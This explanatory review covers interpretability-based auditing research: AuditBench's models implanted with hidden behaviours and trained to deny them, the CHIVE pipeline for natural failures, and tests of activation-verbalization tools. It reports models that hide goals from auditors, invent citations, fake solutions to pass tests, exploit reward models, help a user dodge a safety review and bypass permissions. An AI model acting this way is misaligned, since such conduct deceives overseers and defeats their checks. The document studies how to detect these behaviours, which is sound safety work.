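*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares tools on many models, using 56 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One invents citations about AI safety, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

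The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. Chat-trained models learned from 3,000 conversations demonstrating the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document-trained models learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the assistant had shown the behaviour.

Many of the models then confessed when asked. According to the *AuditBench* release post, document-trained models did so on about 51% of test prompts and chat-trained models on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess, in two ways. The weaker method fine-tuned them on replies with the confession edited out. The stronger method also used the original confessions as examples to avoid, and reduced confession rates to 1–2%. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of hiding them gives 56 models.

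The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under study, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any guess was right. The investigator ran 16 times on every model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

| Tool available besides chat | Success (%) |
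|---|---|
| Automated text completion | 58.0 |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2 |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6 |
| None | 35.5 |
| The same three tools without automation | 34.5–35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

Investigators can use several methods without access to the model's activations. Text completion removes the chat template and lets the model continue raw text. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the investigator writes the start of the model's reply. In the automated versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results.

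The release post gives about 37% for chat alone. Investigators can reach either figure with models trained to keep a secret because the training only stopped the models from admitting the behaviour, so a model that flatters every user still flatters the investigator. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier.

### What the white-box tools added

Sheshadri and colleagues tested five white-box tools: activation oracles, SAEs, the logit lens and two steering vectors. One vector pushed the model towards honesty, and the other towards the replies it gives when someone prefills a confession. The table shows the average percentage-point change in success across the five tools, compared with chat alone.

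| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 |
| Chats | Weaker | Less than 1 either way |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Chats | Stronger | −3.8 |

Each row covers 14 models, so the gains and losses almost cancel. Honesty steering accounts for much of the loss. The other four tools average about 3 points better than chat alone, while each of the automated prompting tools gained at least 16 points.

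The most impressive white-box result came from models that express scepticism about AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation. The release post reports that activation oracles raised success on this behaviour from 0% to 88%. In the current version of the paper, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAE features and 14 with an activation oracle. It also succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with automated prefilling and 15 of 16 with automated text completion. The oracle therefore helped the investigator find a behaviour that chat alone usually missed, but a user could also have found it without access to activations.

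This was also one of six behaviours that the researchers had used to tune their tools, so the 14 successes somewhat overstate how well the tools work. They tuned only on models with the weaker training against confession, which may be one reason the white-box gains disappeared under the stronger training. On document-trained models, the stronger training had less effect on automated text completion, which succeeded in 87% of runs with the weaker training and 83% with the stronger. On chat-trained models with the stronger training, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

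No white-box tool helped the investigator discover that one model praises only Anthropic's researchers. With automated user sampling, the investigator discovered this in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the chat-trained version. Both versions had the weaker training against confession. When asked to write a user's message, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then tested how it treated people from different companies. The white-box tools that return descriptions or features use activations from 50 fixed, general prompts. If nobody in those prompts works at Anthropic, the activations may contain little information about the behavior.

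The ranking is harder to interpret because the automated prompting tools accept a hint from the investigator and run up to 100 new prompts at a time, while the oracle, SAE and logit-lens tools return the same output on every call. Prompting tools without automation did no better than chat, so the automated tools' success depended on the automation. An activation oracle might also do better if it read activations from 100 prompts chosen for the purpose, but AuditBench doesn't include one that does this.

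### Why accurate output often failed to help

Before running the full investigations, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often did not make the investigator more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and propose three reasons for it.

The investigator never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When it could prefill the model's replies, it often chose an opening the model would probably have written anyway.

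Tools also distracted the investigator. Honesty steering made models admit to misconduct they hadn't engaged in, and the investigator followed these false leads. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of these runs it tested ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. On one behaviour, caring strongly about animal welfare, success fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37. However, Petri helped with another behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, where success rose from 17 runs to 41.

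Finally, the investigator sometimes had the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. One model fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The model's active SAE features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for faked solutions. It also misread text evidence when Petri's summaries described a model that grows more enthusiastic as a conversation continues, mistaking the enthusiasm for flattery.

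A more capable investigator might make fewer of these mistakes. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. A better investigator would presumably also be better at chatting and writing prompts, so it's unclear whether results with the white-box tools would improve more.

### An objection under the release post

A reader who commented on the release post had expected white-box tools to do better than prompting on AuditBench, because the researchers had trained the models to resist prompts that ask for a confession but not to hide anything from someone who reads activations. White-box tools mostly did no better, so the reader regarded the result as significant evidence against this use of interpretability and thought the paper had underplayed it.

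Another reader largely agreed but distinguished current tools from all possible ones. Researchers have explored only a small part of what they could do with a model's internals, so much better methods may exist. According to the reply, the result still counts somewhat against looking for them, because people have put considerable effort into similar work with little success.

White-box tools made the investigator worse on the models with stronger training, which supports the objection. But the explanation may be less general, because the activations come from 50 prompts that resemble the ones the models learned to deflect. The researchers also used these 50 prompts to measure confessions. Training a model to reply differently to such prompts may well change its activations on them. Researchers could test this by reading activations from ordinary conversations, where the model still shows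 its hidden behaviour.

### Explaining unexpected replies in ordinary conversations

Most of the failures that developers want to explain arise naturally, without anyone implanting them. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an automated pipeline called CHIVE to look for such failures. All four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

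CHIVE works in four steps:

1. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and samples 30 responses to each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause, and samples 30 new responses to each edited version.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

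A user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain some code with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. With the values 10 and 2, it can return any whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this mistake about the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. The original names seem to have led Gemma to treat "max" as an upper limit on the result.

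Other cases are closer to the failures that jailbreaks and hallucination benchmarks test. A model invented a file name for a tool call because the system prompt told it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. Another model helped an employee secretly avoid a safety review, and the agent traced this to a line in the system prompt that told the model to be "direct, honest, and bold".

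Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits, not the written explanations, because a language model wrote the explanations and many are probably incomplete. From each investigation they take up to four claims that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by 15 or less. The false claims are plausible because the agent thought each of those edits was worth trying.

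### Three tools and no gain

The researchers then gave a second agent the original conversation and one claim, and asked it for the probability that the claim was true. Like Pando, this tests counterfactual simulatability, but on natural behaviours. In some conditions the agent could also call an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or an SAE up to five times. The table gives AUROCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, with three language models as the predicting agent.

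| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the conversation alone, and two made Gemini considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues also found no improvement when the model under study was Qwen3-8B. Trying different numbers of tool calls and token positions did not help, nor did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool.

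The tools did change the agent's predictions. In one case, Gemma claimed that a fragment of decompiled code was a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, but it was a by-product of decompiling. The agent had to predict whether Gemma would give the same explanation if given only the fragment. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned compiler optimisation at every token of the explanation and never mentioned decompilers, which suggested a memorised association. The agent raised its estimate from 0.25 to 0.72, and Gemma did repeat the explanation.

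In another case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. Changing that default removed the behaviour. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions were about listing famous streamers. The agent wrongly lowered its estimate that changing the default would matter, from 0.56 to 0.32.

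To find out what was missing, the researchers examined the autoencoder's output for 479 true claims. Only 3 of the claims (0.6%) had a description explicitly stating that the edited feature caused the behaviour. Such descriptions made up 0.02% of all those the agent requested. When the researchers searched every token of the conversation, instead of only those the agent chose, the share of claims with such a description rose to 1.2%.

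Descriptions often mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but so did the conversation. Weaker hints of a connection appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. These hints alone somewhat predicted whether a claim was true (AUROC 0.60). Adding them to the prediction based on the conversation changed its AUROC by only 0.001, so nearly all of their useful information was already in the conversation.

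With the autoencoder, the agent also predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, and its accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%. An agent that finds no stated cause in the output may take this as evidence that there isn't one, although the output rarely states a cause even when there is one.

### Why the test excludes interventions

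The agent could read activations but not change them, and it couldn't edit the prompt. Each claim is about the effect of a prompt edit, so an agent that could test the edit would learn the answer directly. Activation patching would allow nearly the same experiment, since the agent could replace the activations for "max" and "min" with those for "a" and "b".

This rule is sensible for a prediction test, but it excludes the methods best suited to establishing causes. The result therefore doesn't apply to activation patching, steering or LOCA. It also doesn't apply to gradients, which can be read without changing the model and which helped in Pando. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations alone may not be enough for causal claims, and that an investigator may need the weights or the circuit. They also raise the possibility that activations contain the causal relationship but current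 tools don't extract it.

The rule also doesn't show how much room there was for improvement. An AUROC of 0.81 is well below 1.0, but nobody knows how predictable these edits are without running them.

### Limits that the researchers place on the result

Predicting the effects of these edits has no practical use, because anyone who can sample from the model can run them. A full investigation, from flagging the behaviour to judging the explanation, cost about $1.90 in Claude fees. Developers need interpretability most when they can't design a clean edit, such as when they want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Karvonen and colleagues see their evaluation as a stand-in for such cases, with answers that can be checked. They note that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple mistakes or odd choices, while a plan to deceive a grader may have a clearer internal representation.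 They still regard failure on the simple cases as discouraging for the harder ones.

A second limit is that the agent only judged hypotheses that someone else had proposed. Developers of natural-language autoencoders emphasise that these tools can help suggest new hypotheses. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, which paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

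Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool is needed for such cases. They described four of the autoencoder's published case studies to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without giving the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. One case, in which a model plans its rhymes ahead, is weak evidence because Lindsey and colleagues had published a similar finding in 2025, and the models may have learned it in training. A developer also can't tell from a list of guesses which one to pursue. If checking a guess means searching a huge training set, a tool that singles out the right one could save a lot of work.

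Investigators can also use the same data to train a model to predict its own behaviour, rather than read its activations. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model their own responses and trained them to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. On new conversations, both reached an AUROC within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's.

A model trained to predict its own behaviour doesn't seem to rely on any special self-knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. Training can therefore make a model's answers about itself more useful without giving it better access to its internal states than an outsider has.

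### Descriptions that the input text could have supplied

CHIVE's results suggest that verbal descriptions of activations mostly repeat what is already in the conversation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) tested this possibility on two earlier methods. The paper uses "privileged information" to mean anything that a model's activations reveal and its text does not.

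Patchscopes and LIT both insert activations from one model, the target, into a second model, the verbalizer, which answers a question about them. Patchscopes needs no training when the two models are copies of the same model. LIT fine-tunes the verbalizer to answer these questions, and activation oracles later extended this approach.

For the first control, a text-only baseline, the researchers gave the verbalizer's original model the input text instead of the activations and asked it a standard set of questions, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy was 0.64 from the text, 0.64 with LIT and 0.38 with Patchscopes. With Ministral-8B, it was 0.68 from the text, 0.61 with LIT and 0.27 with Patchscopes. A verbalizer can therefore do well on these questions without learning anything about the target model beyond its input text.

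Reconstructing the input can explain LIT's score only if the activations contain enough information to recover the text. Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations at one layer, then had ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. Its average accuracy was again 0.64. This doesn't prove that LIT works by reconstructing the input, but LIT's score on these questions can't rule it out.

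For the third control, the researchers made up people and trained the target, but not the verbalizer, on their biographies. A verbalizer that conveys the target's knowledge should be able to name each person's country or favourite food. The biographies came in three versions. In the first, the details fit the stereotypes associated with each name. In the second, the researchers shuffled the details between people. In the third, the names and details were all invented words. The table shows Llama's accuracy averaged over six attributes.

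| Biographies | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details that fit the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled details | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Invented names and details | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT's accuracy fell to nearly zero once names no longer hinted at the answers. Patchscopes did slightly better on shuffled details, but it produces one answer per layer and is marked correct if any of them is right, so lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference. When the target had learned the shuffled details, the verbalizers' answers still matched the original, stereotypical details more often than the shuffled ones.

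Li and colleagues then reversed the situation by training the verbalizer on invented biographies that the target had never seen. LIT's accuracy averaged 0.27, compared with 0.24 when both models had learned the biographies, so the target's knowledge made no visible difference.

These controls show that a fluent description can come entirely from the verbalizer. They are weaker evidence that the verbalizers missed information they could have read from the activations. A linear probe trained on the target's activations in the matched case also averaged only about 0.25, with up to ten possible answers for each attribute, so the activations may have contained little of the information in a readable form. The main experiments also don't cover activation oracles or natural-language autoencoders, and they use models of only 8 billion parameters.

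### Why the tools did better in earlier audits

Earlier audits were more favourable to these tools. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores replies during training, and to hide this aim. Four teams of people investigated it in an auditing game, where investigators don't know what the organisers have implanted. Three teams succeeded, some with the help of SAEs. The fourth, which could only use the model through its text interface, failed.

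That comparison can't isolate the value of the SAEs, because the three successful teams also had the training data and reached the answer by finding the relevant documents in it. A later study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gives better evidence that access to activations can help. They had agents investigate the same model, and agents with a natural-language autoencoder found the root cause more effectively than the baselines and could do so without the training data.

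Cywiński and colleagues (2025) built models with secrets, including one that plays the game Taboo by giving hints about a word it must never say. Activation oracles were tested by their developers on three of these secrets and on a model that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. The oracle matched or beat the best earlier method on every task except one, in which ordinary prompting could get the model to reveal its secret.

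The text-only explanation fits the Taboo result poorly. The developers had trained the oracle on the original model, before that model was trained on the secret word, so the oracle couldn't have learned the word in its own training. They took activations from the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn and asked the oracle what the secret was. The target was about to generate a hint, so it may already have been representing the word. By contrast, in Li and colleagues' experiment, a model that has only processed a person's name may not yet have retrieved the person's favourite food.

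Karvonen and colleagues suggest that implanted behaviours are easier to investigate because they leave an anomaly. Fine-tuning on a narrow topic activates related concepts even on unrelated prompts. An investigator can list the active concepts, remove those that the text explains, and examine the rest. If the concept "ship" is active when the user has only said hello, it is worth following up.

This strategy doesn't help with randomNum, because the names "max" and "min" are already in the prompt and the description of the range is already in the reply. The investigator needs evidence about whether the names led to the description, but the tool only lists concepts, and an activation can represent both without indicating that one led to the other.

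The two kinds of test also involve different tasks. In an auditing game, investigators look for what is unusual about a model, and an unexpected concept can reveal that directly. In CHIVE, they have to determine whether a particular part of the prompt caused a particular reply. A tool could help with the first task and be nearly useless for the second, so the results don't conflict.

The way a behaviour is implanted can affect whether a tool helps to find it. In AuditBench, white-box tools helped with document-trained models but not with chat-trained models that showed the same behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore warn against relying on test models made with a single training method. A developer whose model picked up a bias during ordinary training can't know which of these test models it resembles.

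### Testing a claim from a system card

Developers already use interpretability tools in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's testing. Karvonen and colleagues quote one recent card's claim that "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". The claim is about what the model believed, but it reassures readers only if the model would have respected the permissions had it thought the bypass illegitimate, and reading activations doesn't test that.

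To test the claim, a researcher could sample 30 responses to each of three versions of the task: the original, one with an added sentence saying that nobody has authorised any way around the permissions, and one with an added sentence of similar length about something irrelevant. Suppose the model bypasses the permissions in 24 responses to the original, 3 with the prohibition and 23 with the irrelevant sentence. The model's behaviour would then depend on whether the prompt rules out the bypass. If it instead bypassed them in 22 responses with the prohibition, the claim would no longer be reassuring, regardless of what the researcher had inferred from the activations.

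A fall from 24 to 3 would still not prove that the original description was accurate, because the model might have followed the new sentence without ever having viewed the bypass as legitimate. The researcher should therefore run the interpretability tool on all three versions. If it reports that the model views the bypass as legitimate even when the prompt clearly forbids it, the description may come from a bias in the tool.

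Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a similar check on the claim that a model privately suspects it is being tested. This suspicion appeared in their autoencoder's output more often on evaluations than on real conversations, and less often after they rewrote the evaluations to be more realistic. These results support the autoencoder's reading, but they don't show that the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Showing that would require comparing what the model did on the original and rewritten evaluations.

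A description of activations taken after the bypass may reflect the model's later account of what it did, so the researcher should use activations from before the decision. She should also give the same conversation, without the tool's output, to another reader and ask how the model regarded the bypass. If that reader reaches the same conclusion from the model's visible reasoning, the tool has confirmed what the text already supported. Karvonen and colleagues note that most system-card case studies don't include this comparison, so readers can't tell how much the activations added.
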